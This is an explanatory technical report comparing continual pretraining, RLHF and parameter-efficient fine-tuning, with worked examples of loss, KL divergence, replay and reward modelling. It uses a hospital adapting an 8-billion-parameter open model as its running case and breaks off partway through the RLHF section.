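# RLHF, parameter-efficient fine-tuning and continual pretraining compared

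## What it means to adapt a trained language model

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and anyone with a copy can then train it further for a particular use. This report compares three common methods of further training. Continual pretraining gives the model more ordinary text to predict, usually from one field or language. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has the model write answers and trains it to produce the kind people prefer. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small set of parameters, the numbers that determine the model's predictions, and leaves the rest unchanged. Its most widely used form is low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

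Continual pretraining and RLHF are each defined by a training goal, while parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) is defined by a limit on how much of the model may change, whatever the goal. It is therefore a mistake to treat the three as competing options, as people often do.

### The hospital case

Suppose a hospital group wants its own assistant for clinical text and has chosen an open model (one whose weights anyone may download) with 8 billion parameters. The staff want the assistant to be reliable on the terms and facts of their field. They also want it to follow set rules, such as always writing discharge summaries in the same order and never guessing a missing dose. The assistant has to run on modest hardware.

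The group is invented, but its position is common. Xu, Pythoud and colleagues (2026), in *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital*, tested six open models of 8 to 24 billion parameters at Lausanne University Hospital, where regulations prohibit sending patient data to outside services. Their server had three graphics processors (GPUs) with 24 GB of memory each. Commercial models may well be better, but a hospital does not control them. They did better when Lanter, Meisterhans and colleagues, in *Promising performance of locally deployed large language models*, compared answers to orthopaedic patients' questions.

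In the Lausanne study, Xu and colleagues tested six models without adapting them to the hospital's own records, because they judged that most institutions lack the computing power to do so. The results therefore give a fair idea of where an adaptation project starts, but little idea of what it could achieve. When the team hid two made-up sentences about a purple dinosaur in discharge letters, Llama 3.1 8B retrieved the colour almost every time, with an F1 score (a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms) of 99.81%. The models did badly at finding names, dates and other identifying details. The best scored about 0.34, against 0.94 for RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model trained for that one task. A medical version of a model isn't necessarily better than the original. Phi4 ranked highest at translating letters in the automatic evaluation, while Meditron3-Phi4, its medical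 version, did worst, and clinicians found invented content in 55% of its outputs.

*Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) lists 16.6 GiB for the weights of Ministral 3 8B at 16 bits per number, which fits on one 24 GB card. The Lausanne cards did not support the 16-bit format that several of the models use, so the team had to load those models at 32 bits, which doubled the memory they needed. *Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (2026) used a single 16 GB card and limited its models to 8 billion parameters.

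### Tokens, weights and one step of training

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary; "hypothyroidism" might become three or four tokens. The model is a long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. To predict the next token, the software runs the tokens so far through a long series of multiplications and additions with those weights, which produces a probability for each token in the vocabulary. *Controllable AI* (Amo Alonso and Pavone, 2026) puts the number of weights in modern models at between a billion and a trillion. What a model has learned is spread across its weights, so there is no separate table of facts that a hospital could open and correct. Better instructions in the prompt can change an answer without changing the weights.

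Training needs a number for how poor a prediction was, which is the loss. For ordinary text it is

L = −Σ log p(token | earlier tokens),

where the sum runs over the tokens of the text. Take a record that opens "The patient has" and continues with two tokens, "a" and "fever". Say the model gave "a" a probability of 0.5 and then, with "a" in place, gave "fever" 0.2. The loss on the two tokens is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.2 = 0.69 + 1.61 = 2.30. Had the model given both tokens a probability of 1, the loss would be zero. Truth does not enter into it: if the record is wrong and the patient has no fever, the arithmetic is the same.

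To reduce the loss, the software computes its gradient, which is a figure for each weight showing how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. Every weight then moves a little the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient.

For example, a toy model might have only two weights, a raw score for "fever" and a raw score for everything else, which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. If the token that occurs is "fever", the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8 for the "fever" score and +0.8 for the other. One update with a learning rate of 0.5 raises the "fever" score by 0.4 and lowers the other by 0.4. The probability of "fever" rises from 0.20 to about 0.36, and the loss on that token drops from 1.61 to 1.03.

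Real training uses far smaller steps. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) gives the peak learning rates for OLMo 2, an open model family, as 0.0003 in the first training and 0.00001 in later fine-tuning. Small steps are safer because a real model has no weight used only for fevers. The weights that change to make this record more likely also help predict contracts, recipes and Portuguese, so training that improves the model on one kind of text can make it worse on another. This is called forgetting.

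### From base model to instruct model

Pretraining, the first and largest round of training, applies the next-token loss to a huge general collection of text. The result is a base model, which continues the text it is given. Lambert illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base gives the right name, but goes on to mention the governor of Florida, then John McCain, then stray fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a further-trained version of that base model, gives the name and the dates of the two terms, then stops.

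Tülu 3 is an instruct model: a base model with additional training in following instructions and holding a conversation. The first stage of that training is normally supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People collect prompts with good example answers and wrap them in a fixed layout whose markers show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Then they train on the result with the same next-token loss as before. The usual difference lies in what they count:

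L = −Σ log p(answer token | prompt, earlier answer tokens).

If the hospital trains on pairs of case notes and finished summaries, the model uses the notes to predict each summary token, but only the summary tokens add to the loss, because the hospital needs the model to learn to write summaries and has no use for generated notes.

Counting only the answer tokens in the loss is a convention, and perhaps not the best one. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) trained five base models on three datasets, testing 35 weightings of prompt and answer tokens for each pairing. The conventional weighting had the best average score over five benchmarks in none of the 15 pairings, and full weight on both, which is the continual-pretraining loss, had the best in one. The best weighting beat the convention by 6.55% on average, though by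 less than 2% in several pairings. The average is somewhat inflated because the best of the 35 weightings was chosen on the same benchmarks used to measure the gain. The study still shows how similar SFT and continual pretraining are, since they share a loss formula and differ in their data and in which tokens count.

The difference between base and instruct models matters a good deal for the hospital. Meditron-7B was continually pretrained on medical papers and guidelines, but *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) notes that it has no training in following structured task instructions. Xu and colleagues excluded another medical model, BioMedGPT-LM-7B, for the same reason.

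The group also has to decide which version to start from. Apertus 1.5 8B is a reasonable candidate. It is fully open, meaning that its developers released the training data and recipe along with the weights. In *Apertus 1.5* (2026), they report that it leads the other fully open models of its size on knowledge and instruction following, though OLMo 3 is ahead on mathematics and code. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the public can download the base model and a checkpoint from each later stage of training. If the group starts from the instruct version, continual pretraining can weaken its ability to follow instructions. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on German medical web text. Its average on four German medical tests rose from 59.1% to 64.9%, but it lost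 some of its instruction-following ability. They regard the best order of continual pretraining and instruction tuning as an open question.

### Measuring how far a model has moved

Since further training can do harm, it helps to have a measure of how much a model's predictions have changed. The standard one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For probabilities P from the new model and Q from the old one,

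KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x)/Q(x)),

with the sum over all possible outcomes x. Suppose that at some point in a summary the old model gave "stable" and "improving" 0.5 each, and the new one gives them 0.7 and 0.3. Then the divergence is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) = 0.236 − 0.153, or about 0.08 nats, a nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Identical predictions would give zero. A lurch to 0.99 and 0.01 would give 0.64. Order matters too: with old and new swapped, the example comes to 0.087 instead of 0.082, which is why KL is not strictly a distance, although practitioners often call it one.

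Adding up this sum over every possible answer to a prompt is infeasible, so, as Lambert explains, the software samples answers from the new model and averages the difference between the log-probabilities that the two models assign to them. Most RLHF systems subtract a multiple of this quantity, the KL penalty, from the reward, which reduces the benefit of high-scoring answers that the old model would rarely have produced. The plain next-token loss has no such penalty, so continual pretraining and SFT keep moving the model towards the new text for as long as training continues, unless someone adds a restraint such as replay, which mixes in older training data.

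### Three questions about any training run

You can understand most of what a training run did by knowing what the training scores, where the training text comes from, and which weights are allowed to change.

Continual pretraining scores every token of existing documents. SFT usually scores the tokens of example answers written by a person or another model. In RLHF, the model being trained generates the text, and a reward model that has learned from human comparisons gives each whole answer a single score. Lambert stresses that SFT pushes the model, token by token, towards one particular text, whereas RLHF works on complete responses and can also push the model away from bad ones.

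How a model's answers can be scored depends on the task. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (KMed Team, NAVER, 2026) describes training a medical model to run on hospitals' own machines. Diagnosis prediction has reference answers, but a clinical inquiry has no single correct response, so the team judged responses to inquiries against rubrics, or written lists of criteria. Our hospital's demand for a set manner of answering would also mostly need to be judged with rubrics.

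Continual pretraining, SFT and RLHF can each update all of a model's weights, which is full fine-tuning, or keep nearly all of them fixed and train a small addition, which is PEFT. LoRA, for example, is a PEFT method that adds the product of two thin trainable matrices to a frozen weight matrix. *Beyond Static Models*, a survey by Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), similarly divides adaptation into continual pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment, and places PEFT within these stages as a family of methods.

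*Locally Deployable Small Language Models for Emergency Department Decision Support* (2026) is a well-posed comparison of LoRA, full fine-tuning and prefix tuning for adapting models to emergency departments. Prefix tuning is a PEFT method that here trained 20 artificial tokens in front of the input. Every version was trained for three passes over the data. LoRA and full fine-tuning also used the same learning rate, so those two differ mainly in which weights could change. By contrast, *Personalized Diabetes Treatment Support Using Large Language Models* uses the label "LoRA fine-tuning" for the training of three models on patients' records. The label describes only the restriction on the weights, not the training objective.

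RLHF sets the training objective and LoRA limits how many weights are trained, so the hospital doesn't have to choose between them. It can first ask whether example summaries are enough or whether it also needs RLHF, and then whether LoRA is enough or every weight has to be trained. The answers may affect each other, since a small set of weights could be enough for one objective but not for another. PEFT does little to help the hospital run the model on modest hardware, because LoRA reduces the memory needed for training but leaves the finished model about as large as before. Choosing an 8-billion-parameter model has already mostly met that need.

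| Method | What the training scores | Where the text comes from | Which weights may move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual pretraining | Every token | Existing documents, mostly unlabelled | Not specified |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Each token of the answer, usually not the prompt | Example answers from people or other models | Not specified |
| RLHF | The whole answer, through a learned reward | The model's own answers | Not specified |
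| PEFT (including LoRA) | Not specified | Not specified | A small set, usually new weights added to a frozen model |

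## Continual pretraining on new text

Continual pretraining trains an existing model further on next-token prediction, using a large body of new, mostly unlabelled text and computing the loss on every token. A hospital would consider it if the model were weak on clinical language in general, but it would be far more training than needed just to fix the order of headings in a discharge summary.

### What counts as continual pretraining

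The first pretraining uses the same loss as continual pretraining but starts from random weights, so there is nothing to forget. Mid-training, which also uses this loss, is a late phase of the original pretraining in which the developers switch to selected data, usually while they still have the old corpus. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026) groups mid-training with continual pretraining on a single field, since both bring in specialised data late. The two differ mostly in circumstance. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek took a copy of its own DeepSeek-V2, saved before the learning rate had come down, and trained it on 6 trillion more tokens to improve its coding. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024) count this as continual pretraining in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, but someone else could fairly call it mid-training.

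SFT is easier to distinguish from continual pretraining because it trains on example answers, and its runs tend to be much smaller. In *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues (2025) use the term continual pretraining for runs of about 100 billion new tokens. They note that the risk of forgetting grows with the number of steps on new data.

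A corpus that mixes question-and-answer pairs into raw documents is harder to classify. Suppose the hospital collects clinical guidelines and puts a few pairs after each one. If the training software computes the loss on both the questions and the answers, as it does for the other text, the objective hasn't changed and this is continual pretraining on an unusual corpus. If it computes the loss on the answers but not the questions, the training on those pairs is SFT and the run mixes two objectives.

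*DKL* (2026), a method for adding knowledge to instruct models, includes experiments that vary the number of synthetic pairs from none upwards. *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Baichuan-M2's developers put worked reasoning into the medical model's pretraining text. The definition of continual pretraining becomes unclear only when pairs make up nearly the whole corpus and every token still counts toward the loss. Such a run applies the continual pretraining loss to SFT data, so it is better to state the share of pairs and which tokens count toward the loss than to argue over the name.

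### The recipe

In 2020, Gururangan and colleagues continued the pretraining of RoBERTa on text from particular fields and tasks. RoBERTa learns by filling in hidden words, but later work applied the same idea to models that predict the next word. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, a 2023 study of a 410-million-parameter model, examined how to raise the learning rate again after pretraining had lowered it. Ibrahim and colleagues then put together the recipe that most later work starts from: raising the learning rate, letting it decay again, and mixing in some of the old data.

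The first step is to choose a corpus. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) lists the corpus sizes of earlier projects: 46.7 billion tokens for the medical Meditron models, 30 billion for the legal SaulLM-7B, and at least 520 billion for Code Llama. The smallest corpus listed, for a medical model, has 14.9 billion tokens. A hospital that writes 50,000 letters a year, at 1,000 tokens each, produces 50 million tokens annually and would need about 300 years to reach that size. It would have to add published medical text or find another method.

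Next the team decides what share of the training text should be replay, meaning text from the model's original training data. This text is easy to get for a fully open model such as Apertus, because it is public. With most other open models, the team has to find public text that resembles the original.

Then comes the learning rate. In the experiments of Ibrahim and colleagues, the rate peaked at 0.0003 in the first pretraining and ended at 0.00003. For the new run they raised it in a straight line over the first 1% of steps and lowered it along a cosine curve:

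rate = min + ½ (max − min)(1 + cos πs),

where s goes from 0 to 1 over the decay. With the same two limits, the rate is 0.0003 at the start of the decay, 0.000165 halfway and 0.00003 at the end. The length of the warm-up hardly mattered. Warm-ups of 0%, 0.5%, 1% and 2% of the steps gave similar losses after 50 billion tokens, though starting at the full rate caused a brief spike. The decision to raise the rate at all mattered much more. A model that stayed at 0.00003 forgot least, but when the new text was German it also learned least.

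During training, the team measures the loss on two sets of held-out text, one from the new field and one general. The new-field loss alone would not show whether the model was getting worse at general English. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest first trying several replay shares in short runs, because their differences show up early. Task tests are also useful, since two models with nearly the same loss can score quite differently.

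### Why a higher learning rate causes forgetting

Let g_new be the gradient on the new text and g_old the gradient on the old. A small step that lowers the new loss changes the old loss by roughly

−η (g_new · g_old),

where η is the learning rate. If the dot product is positive, learning the new text also helps with the old. If it is negative, the old loss goes up, and nothing in the new text corrects the damage.

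Replay adds the missing correction. With a share r of old text in each batch, the change in the old loss becomes roughly

−η [(1 − r)(g_new · g_old) + r |g_old|²],

and the second term always pushes it down. Say the dot product is −1 and |g_old|² is 9. Without replay, each step raises the old loss by η. With 10% replay the bracket is −0.9 + 0.9, and the old loss stays where it is.

At the start of a run, g_old is close to zero because the model has just finished training on the old text. Replay therefore has little effect at first, and its effect grows as the model forgets that text.

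These formulas hold only for small steps. Late in the first pretraining, tiny steps let the weights settle where the loss is low, and a much larger step can move them away from there, whatever the text. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by raising the learning rate while continuing to train on the Pile, the English collection the model had already trained on. The loss still rose, by 0.1 at its peak for a maximum rate of 0.0003 and by 0.2 for 0.0006. When they switched to SlimPajama, a newer English collection, the rises were 0.35 and 0.45. In both cases, about 0.25 of the rise came with the new data, and the rest came from the learning rate.

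Developers can avoid this by holding the learning rate at a moderate constant value, lowering it only to finish a version for release, and starting the next round of training from the copy of the model saved before that drop. Ibrahim and colleagues found that this worked about as well as the cosine schedule, but they tested it only on a 405-million-parameter model and without changing the kind of data.

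### How much replay

A small amount of replay prevents much of the forgetting. Ibrahim and colleagues trained a 405-million-parameter model on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, reaching a loss of 2.17 on that dataset, and then on 200 billion tokens of mostly German text. Replayed Pile tokens replaced German ones, so every continued run used the same amount of compute.

| Share of replay | Loss on English | Loss on German | Average |
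|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.56 | 1.11 | 2.34 |
| 1% | 2.83 | 1.12 | 1.97 |
| 5% | 2.57 | 1.12 | 1.85 |
| 10% | 2.46 | 1.13 | 1.80 |
| 25% | 2.33 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| 50% | 2.24 | 1.22 | 1.73 |
| New model trained on both from scratch | 2.26 | 1.25 | 1.75 |

Using 1% replay removed more than half of the forgetting and raised the loss on German by 0.01. With 25% replay, the average loss matched that of a new model trained on all 500 billion tokens. For the smaller shift from the Pile to SlimPajama, 5% replay was enough to come close to a model trained from scratch on both datasets.

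That milder shift also worked at 10 billion parameters, where the model with 5% replay averaged 47.68% on standard tests and the one trained from scratch averaged 48.00%. The gap was much larger on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, where they scored 28.79% and 37.78% respectively. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that their models had seen too little text. They add that another group later used 60% replay and its MMLU score improved.

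Abbes and colleagues trained models on English, then French, then German, with 100 billion tokens of each. They compared replay shares of 0%, 25% and 50%. The final loss, averaged over the three languages, was 2.90, 2.40 and 2.29 for a model of 560 million parameters, and 1.47, 1.08 and 0.97 for one of 6 billion. In the smaller model, however, going from 25% to 50% replay lowered the loss on English and French but raised it on German from 1.91 to 2.34.

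Abbes and colleagues kept all the new text and added the replay on top, so their percentages mean something slightly different from those in the German table. A 25% share took 1.33 times the computation per new token, and 50% took twice as much. They found that a larger model would have been a better use of the extra computation for going from 25% to 50% replay, but not for the first 25%. They achieved a further gain with almost no extra computation by moving the weights most of the way back towards an earlier copy every 500 batches, which favours changes that suit both old and new text. At 6 billion parameters and 25% replay, this lowered the average loss from 1.08 to 0.91.

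### Which old text to replay

Work in 2026 has turned to choosing the replayed examples. Some old material survives new training with no help, and rehearsing it wastes computation.

*When to Review* (Atreya, Batra and colleagues, 2026) replays training examples on a schedule borrowed from flashcard software. Each example has its own review interval, which grows if the model still predicts the example well, for instance from 1 step to 6, then 15, then 38. If the prediction has become poor, the interval returns to 1. In a test on TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, with updated Wikipedia text, accuracy on questions about the old text fell from 54.3% before the update to 11.7% after training without replay. It was 25.2% with random replay at a 20% share and 49.0% with scheduled replay at the same nominal share.

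I would not read 11.7% as a pure measure of lost facts.

Questions in this format usually offer four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Part of the collapse may have occurred because the model lost the ability to answer in the expected form. The effect was much smaller in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, which scored 50.2% before the update and, after it, 43.0% without replay, 46.2% with random replay and 51.6% with the schedule.

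*Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) scores twice as many old and new examples as each batch needs, then trains on the top half. A new example's score is its current loss minus its loss under a specialist model already trained on the new field, which estimates how much is left to learn. An old example's score is its current loss minus its loss under the original model, which measures how much the model has forgotten. For example, a new contract clause with a loss of 2.1 now and 1.6 under the specialist scores 0.5. An old page of mathematics whose loss has risen from 1.2 under the original model to 1.9 now scores 0.7, so it ranks above the clause.

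With this method, a 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model learned legal text as well as it did with a fixed 10% share of replay, and its general loss rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125. The method doesn't require picking a share in advance, but it needs an extra training run to make the specialist, plus the scoring, so a team that can run a few short trials of fixed shares may not gain much.

Replay also permits a higher learning rate. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on English and continued training it on Spanish at various learning rates. Low rates reduced forgetting but slowed training, and halving an already low rate doubled the number of steps needed. With replay in the batch, the model could train at a high rate and reach the same Spanish loss much sooner, without the usual damage to its English. The model had only 6 million parameters,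 so the size of the speedup in an 8-billion-parameter model is unknown.

Teams that don't have the original data can use text generated by the model instead, according to the same study. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct produced passages that looked like pretraining data when prompted with only the start-of-text marker. Marek and colleagues then trained it on Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, with a KL penalty for changing its predictions on those passages. This removed nearly all the forgetting. Public text from another model's training set worked equally well with the KL penalty, but ordinary next-token training on that text made forgetting worse.

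Thede and colleagues got better results with borrowed text. They replayed Nemotron's data while training Qwen3.5 models with the ordinary loss. When trained on legal text, the 9-billion-parameter model lost 60% less on general tasks than it did without replay. Model size and the choice of borrowed text could both explain the disagreement. A team replaying borrowed text should check general tasks directly, because a good loss on that text may be a poor measure of the model's own earlier abilities.

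Replay can't free up capacity in a model that has none to spare. Marek and colleagues pretrained two 6-million-parameter models, one on 17,000 tokens per parameter and the other on 20. The first could learn Spanish only by losing English, while the second could improve at Spanish and keep its English. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens has seen about 1,900 tokens per parameter, which is between these two ratios.

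Replay also poses a privacy problem, which Chen and colleagues raise for the method in general. In the hospital's first update, the old data are public text. In the second, they also include the patient records from the first, which the hospital must keep if it wants to replay them.

### Predicting the best mixture

Trying many mixtures at full size is expensive. A scaling law is a formula fitted to small runs that predicts the result of larger ones. Que, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *D-CPT Law*, propose

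L(N, D, r) = E + A/N^α + B·r^η/D^β + C/(r + ε)^γ.

L is the loss on held-out text from one corpus, N the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens, and r the share of those tokens that come from that corpus. The other nine symbols are constants to fit, including η, which is not the learning rate here. E is the loss that no amount of training removes. The second term shrinks as the model grows. The third has r in its numerator because extra tokens help most when many of them come from the corpus. The last term shrinks as r increases.

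The team fits the formula twice, once for general text and once for the new field. It can then set a limit on how much the general loss may rise, as *Rethinking Data Mixture for Large Language Models* (2025) explains. If the general loss is 2.50 and the hospital will accept a 3% rise, the team considers only the shares of medical text that keep the general loss below 2.575, then picks the one with the lowest predicted medical loss.

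Que and colleagues fitted the law on Qwen models of 0.5 to 4 billion parameters, with nine mixtures in each of six fields, including medicine and law. It accounted for more than 97% of the variation in loss. They checked one mixture of code and general text on a 7-billion-parameter model, and the prediction held. They report training sizes of 0.1 to 26 billion tokens, but the 20,000 steps they describe come to about 2.6 billion.

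When r is zero, the formula's third term vanishes and D drops out, so the predicted general loss is the same after one billion tokens as after twenty billion. But a model trained without replay normally keeps forgetting as training continues. The formula is therefore more useful for choosing among mixtures than for estimating the harm of omitting replay. A similar formula in *CMR Scaling Law* (2024) is based on only two fields, finance and academic papers, and works for one model size at a time.

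Que and colleagues used only corpora large enough that no text had to be repeated. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) examined scarce corpora, which do have to be repeated, and found that a formula treating all tokens as interchangeable failed completely to predict the best share for them. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that when a small corpus is repeated too often, the loss on held-out text from the field falls for a while and then rises as the model starts to memorise the documents.

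### When the corpus is small

Yang and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B, a base model, on 4,609 multiple-choice questions about 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. The model answered without access to the texts and scored 39.49%. It scored lower after continual pretraining on the raw texts, even though the researchers had tuned the number of passes and the share of replay.

They suggest two reasons. Heavy training on a narrow set of texts may make the model worse at English in general. The texts also state most facts only once and in one way, and a model that has learned "A is B" from a single sentence often fails to answer "A" when asked about B.

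Yang and colleagues responded by having a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, turn the small corpus into a large one. It first listed the people, places and ideas in each document. Then, given the document, it wrote a passage on how the items in each pair and each group of three relate. This produced 455 million tokens, about 350 for every original one. Training Llama 3 8B on them for two passes, with replay, raised its score to 56.22%. Accuracy grew roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens, so each doubling added about the same amount. Plain paraphrases helped much less, and the team stopped making them at 38 million tokens.

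Rewriting the source text adds no facts, but it can help by stating connections that the source only implies. Suppose one page of a hospital guideline links a drug to kidney clearance, and another links kidney clearance to a lower dose in old age. A model trained on the raw pages may learn both links but miss the connection between the drug and the lower dose, which a synthetic passage about the drug and old age would state directly. In Yang and colleagues' mathematical model, accuracy levels off once the synthetic text has stated every connection that follows from the source.

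Without the texts, GPT-4 scored only 51.30%, less than the 8-billion-parameter model after training, so the smaller model can't have learned only what GPT-4 already knew about the books. GPT-4's skill at reading them surely helped, though, and a hospital that may not send records outside would need a model it can run itself to write the training text.

Later methods keep the idea but produce the text differently. *SPA* (2026) uses carefully designed prompts that need only the documents, not a sample of the questions the model will be asked. *DKL* is designed to need less synthetic text. Its result was within 2.24% of what it achieved with eight times as many synthetic pairs, while a rival method, PA-RAG, gained more than 10% from the same increase. Even without any pairs, training on the corpus with DKL beat both rival methods at answering questions, so raw text may have failed in Yang and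 colleagues' experiment partly because of how they trained on it.

### What people use it for

The classic use of continual pretraining is to teach a model a new language. Thede and colleagues adapted Qwen3.5-9B to German in 2026, and its general loss rose by only 0.028. If the language is far from the original training data, the model's existing vocabulary may split its words into many small fragments, and more training doesn't change the vocabulary. Ibrahim and colleagues left this problem for later work.

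In specialist fields, teams often train on records as well as literature. Ren and colleagues describe EHR-R1, a medical model whose developers continued pretraining on 3.5 million records that track patients over time. Our hospital has this kind of data, but probably not as much of it.

Because libraries and coding habits change, Atreya and colleagues updated models by training them on GitHub projects begun after July 2024, in thirteen programming languages, while replaying code from projects that existed before January 2022. To teach newer facts, they compared copies of Wikipedia from two dates and trained only on the new or changed sentences. This avoided repeating thousands of pages on which the model had effectively already been trained.

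### When retrieval does the job better

Models often don't need further training to use facts from documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. Yang and colleagues tested RAG on the same questions about the 265 texts.

| Model | No documents | With retrieval | Whole document in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
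| Llama 3 8B | 39.49% | 60.35% | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B after synthetic continual pretraining | 56.22% | 62.60% | not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.81% | not tested | 72.60% |
| GPT-4 | 51.30% | not tested | 86.09% |

Retrieval alone beat training alone by about four points, and it needed no synthetic text or changes to the weights. Training on top of retrieval added a little over two points. The choice of reader model made a much bigger difference. GPT-4 with the right document in its prompt scored more than 23 points above the best Llama result. The documents averaged about 5,000 tokens, so one fit easily in the prompt.

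The test made retrieval easy, however, because every question named the article and its author. The right article was among the top eight passages 99.63% of the time. A doctor who asks why a patient's sodium keeps falling doesn't name the guideline that answers the question. If the search misses that guideline, the model has only its own knowledge to use.

For the hospital's drug doses and local protocols, retrieval is still the better choice, because staff can replace a protocol the day it changes and see which passage an answer came from. A short protocol that applies to every summary can go in the prompt. Continual pretraining makes more sense when the model would misread the material even if retrieval found the right passage, as might happen with a language that was rare in its training data or notes full of local abbreviations.

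## Reinforcement learning from human feedback

RLHF trains a model on people's judgments of its own answers. People compare answers the model has written, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model then trains to write answers that the second one scores highly. A model can learn how medical text usually reads from clinical guidelines and case reports, but these contain no judgments of the model's own summaries.

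### Why comparisons are easier to collect

Clinicians have to write the example answers that the hospital uses for training. A good discharge summary takes a while to write, and two physicians would write it differently. Choosing the better of two drafts is usually quicker. Lambert gives this difference between judging an answer and producing one as a core reason why preference data work so well.

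Another problem with written rules is that people often can't specify what they can easily judge. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, compares two explanations of the moon landing for a six-year-old. One is a dry account of the Apollo program, the descent to the surface and the collection of samples. In the other, people build a special rocket, and two astronauts walk around and come home safely. Nearly everyone would pick the rocket version, but a formula that did so would have to account for vocabulary, sentence length and what a child already knows, and it might still fail on the next question. Researchers first used comparisons on simulated robots and Atari games, where people have the same difficulty; few could write an equation for a good backflip, though anyone can see which of two is better.

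The chosen answer doesn't have to be correct, only better than the alternative, so a pair of flawed answers can still be useful. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that politeness, tone and harmlessness are also hard to capture in a single "correct" response for a model to imitate.

Comparisons lose much of this advantage when checking an output takes as long as writing one. For example, a clinician checking two summaries for a wrong dose has to go back to the notes, and one who skips that step will tend to choose the summary that reads better.

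### Supervised fine-tuning and the reward model

The standard recipe has three steps: SFT, reward modelling, and policy optimisation. It became standard with InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI made from its base model GPT-3 and described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022).

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first because a base model may continue a question with more questions, which gives people little to compare. Ouyang and colleagues trained GPT-3 for 16 passes over answers written by labellers, whom they paid to write and judge text. Judging by the loss on held-out answers, the models were overfitting after one pass. Further passes still improved human ratings, so even at this stage next-token loss was a poor guide to what people liked.

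In the second step, the model generates several answers to each prompt and labellers rank them. The developers then copy the SFT model and replace its last layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with one that produces a single number. This copy becomes the reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and outputs a score r(x, y) for the answer.

To learn scores from comparisons, the training software needs a link between the two. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model from statistics, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

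P(w preferred to l) = σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z).

Here w is the answer the labeller chose and l the one the labeller rejected. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability:

L = −log σ(r_w − r_l).

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen summary 2.0 and the rejected one 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the model predicts an 82% chance of the labeller's choice, and the loss is 0.20. If the labeller had chosen the other summary, the loss would have been 1.70, and the gradient on each score would have been more than four times as large in magnitude.

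Comparisons determine only the differences between reward scores, so a reward of 2.0 means nothing on its own. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their scores so that the labellers' own written answers averaged zero.

The loss also doesn't account for how strongly a labeller preferred one response. Some teams collect preferences on an eight-point scale, from much better to much worse, and then keep only which response won. For Llama 2, Meta proposed subtracting a margin from the score difference in the loss, with a larger margin for clearer wins. With a margin of 1, scores of 2.0 and 0.5 would give a loss of 0.47 instead of 0.20, so training would push the scores further apart.

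Ranking several answers at once produces many comparisons with little labelling effort. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank 4 to 9 answers per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. When they shuffled all the pairs, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data because each answer appeared in several pairs. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one prompt in the same batch.

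### The reward and the penalty

In the third step, the language model writes answers and trains to increase their scores. In this role people call it the policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next token. It would be risky to maximise the score alone, since the reward model has seen only a limited range of answers and its scores elsewhere may be nonsense. The objective therefore includes the KL penalty, measured from a reference model, normally the SFT model:

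maximise E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x))].

π is the policy, π_ref the reference model, and E the average over prompts and over answers that the policy writes. The logarithm compares how probable the answer is under the two models, and β sets the price of a difference.

Take two answers to the same prompt. Answer A has a reward of 2.0 and a log-ratio of 5, and answer B has a reward of 2.3 and a log-ratio of 12.

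| Answer | Reward | Log-ratio | Net value at β = 0.1 | Net value at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 5 | 1.5 | 1.90 |
| B | 2.3 | 12 | 1.1 | 2.06 |

At β = 0.1 the penalty cancels B's higher score, and at β = 0.02 it doesn't. The switch comes at about 0.043.

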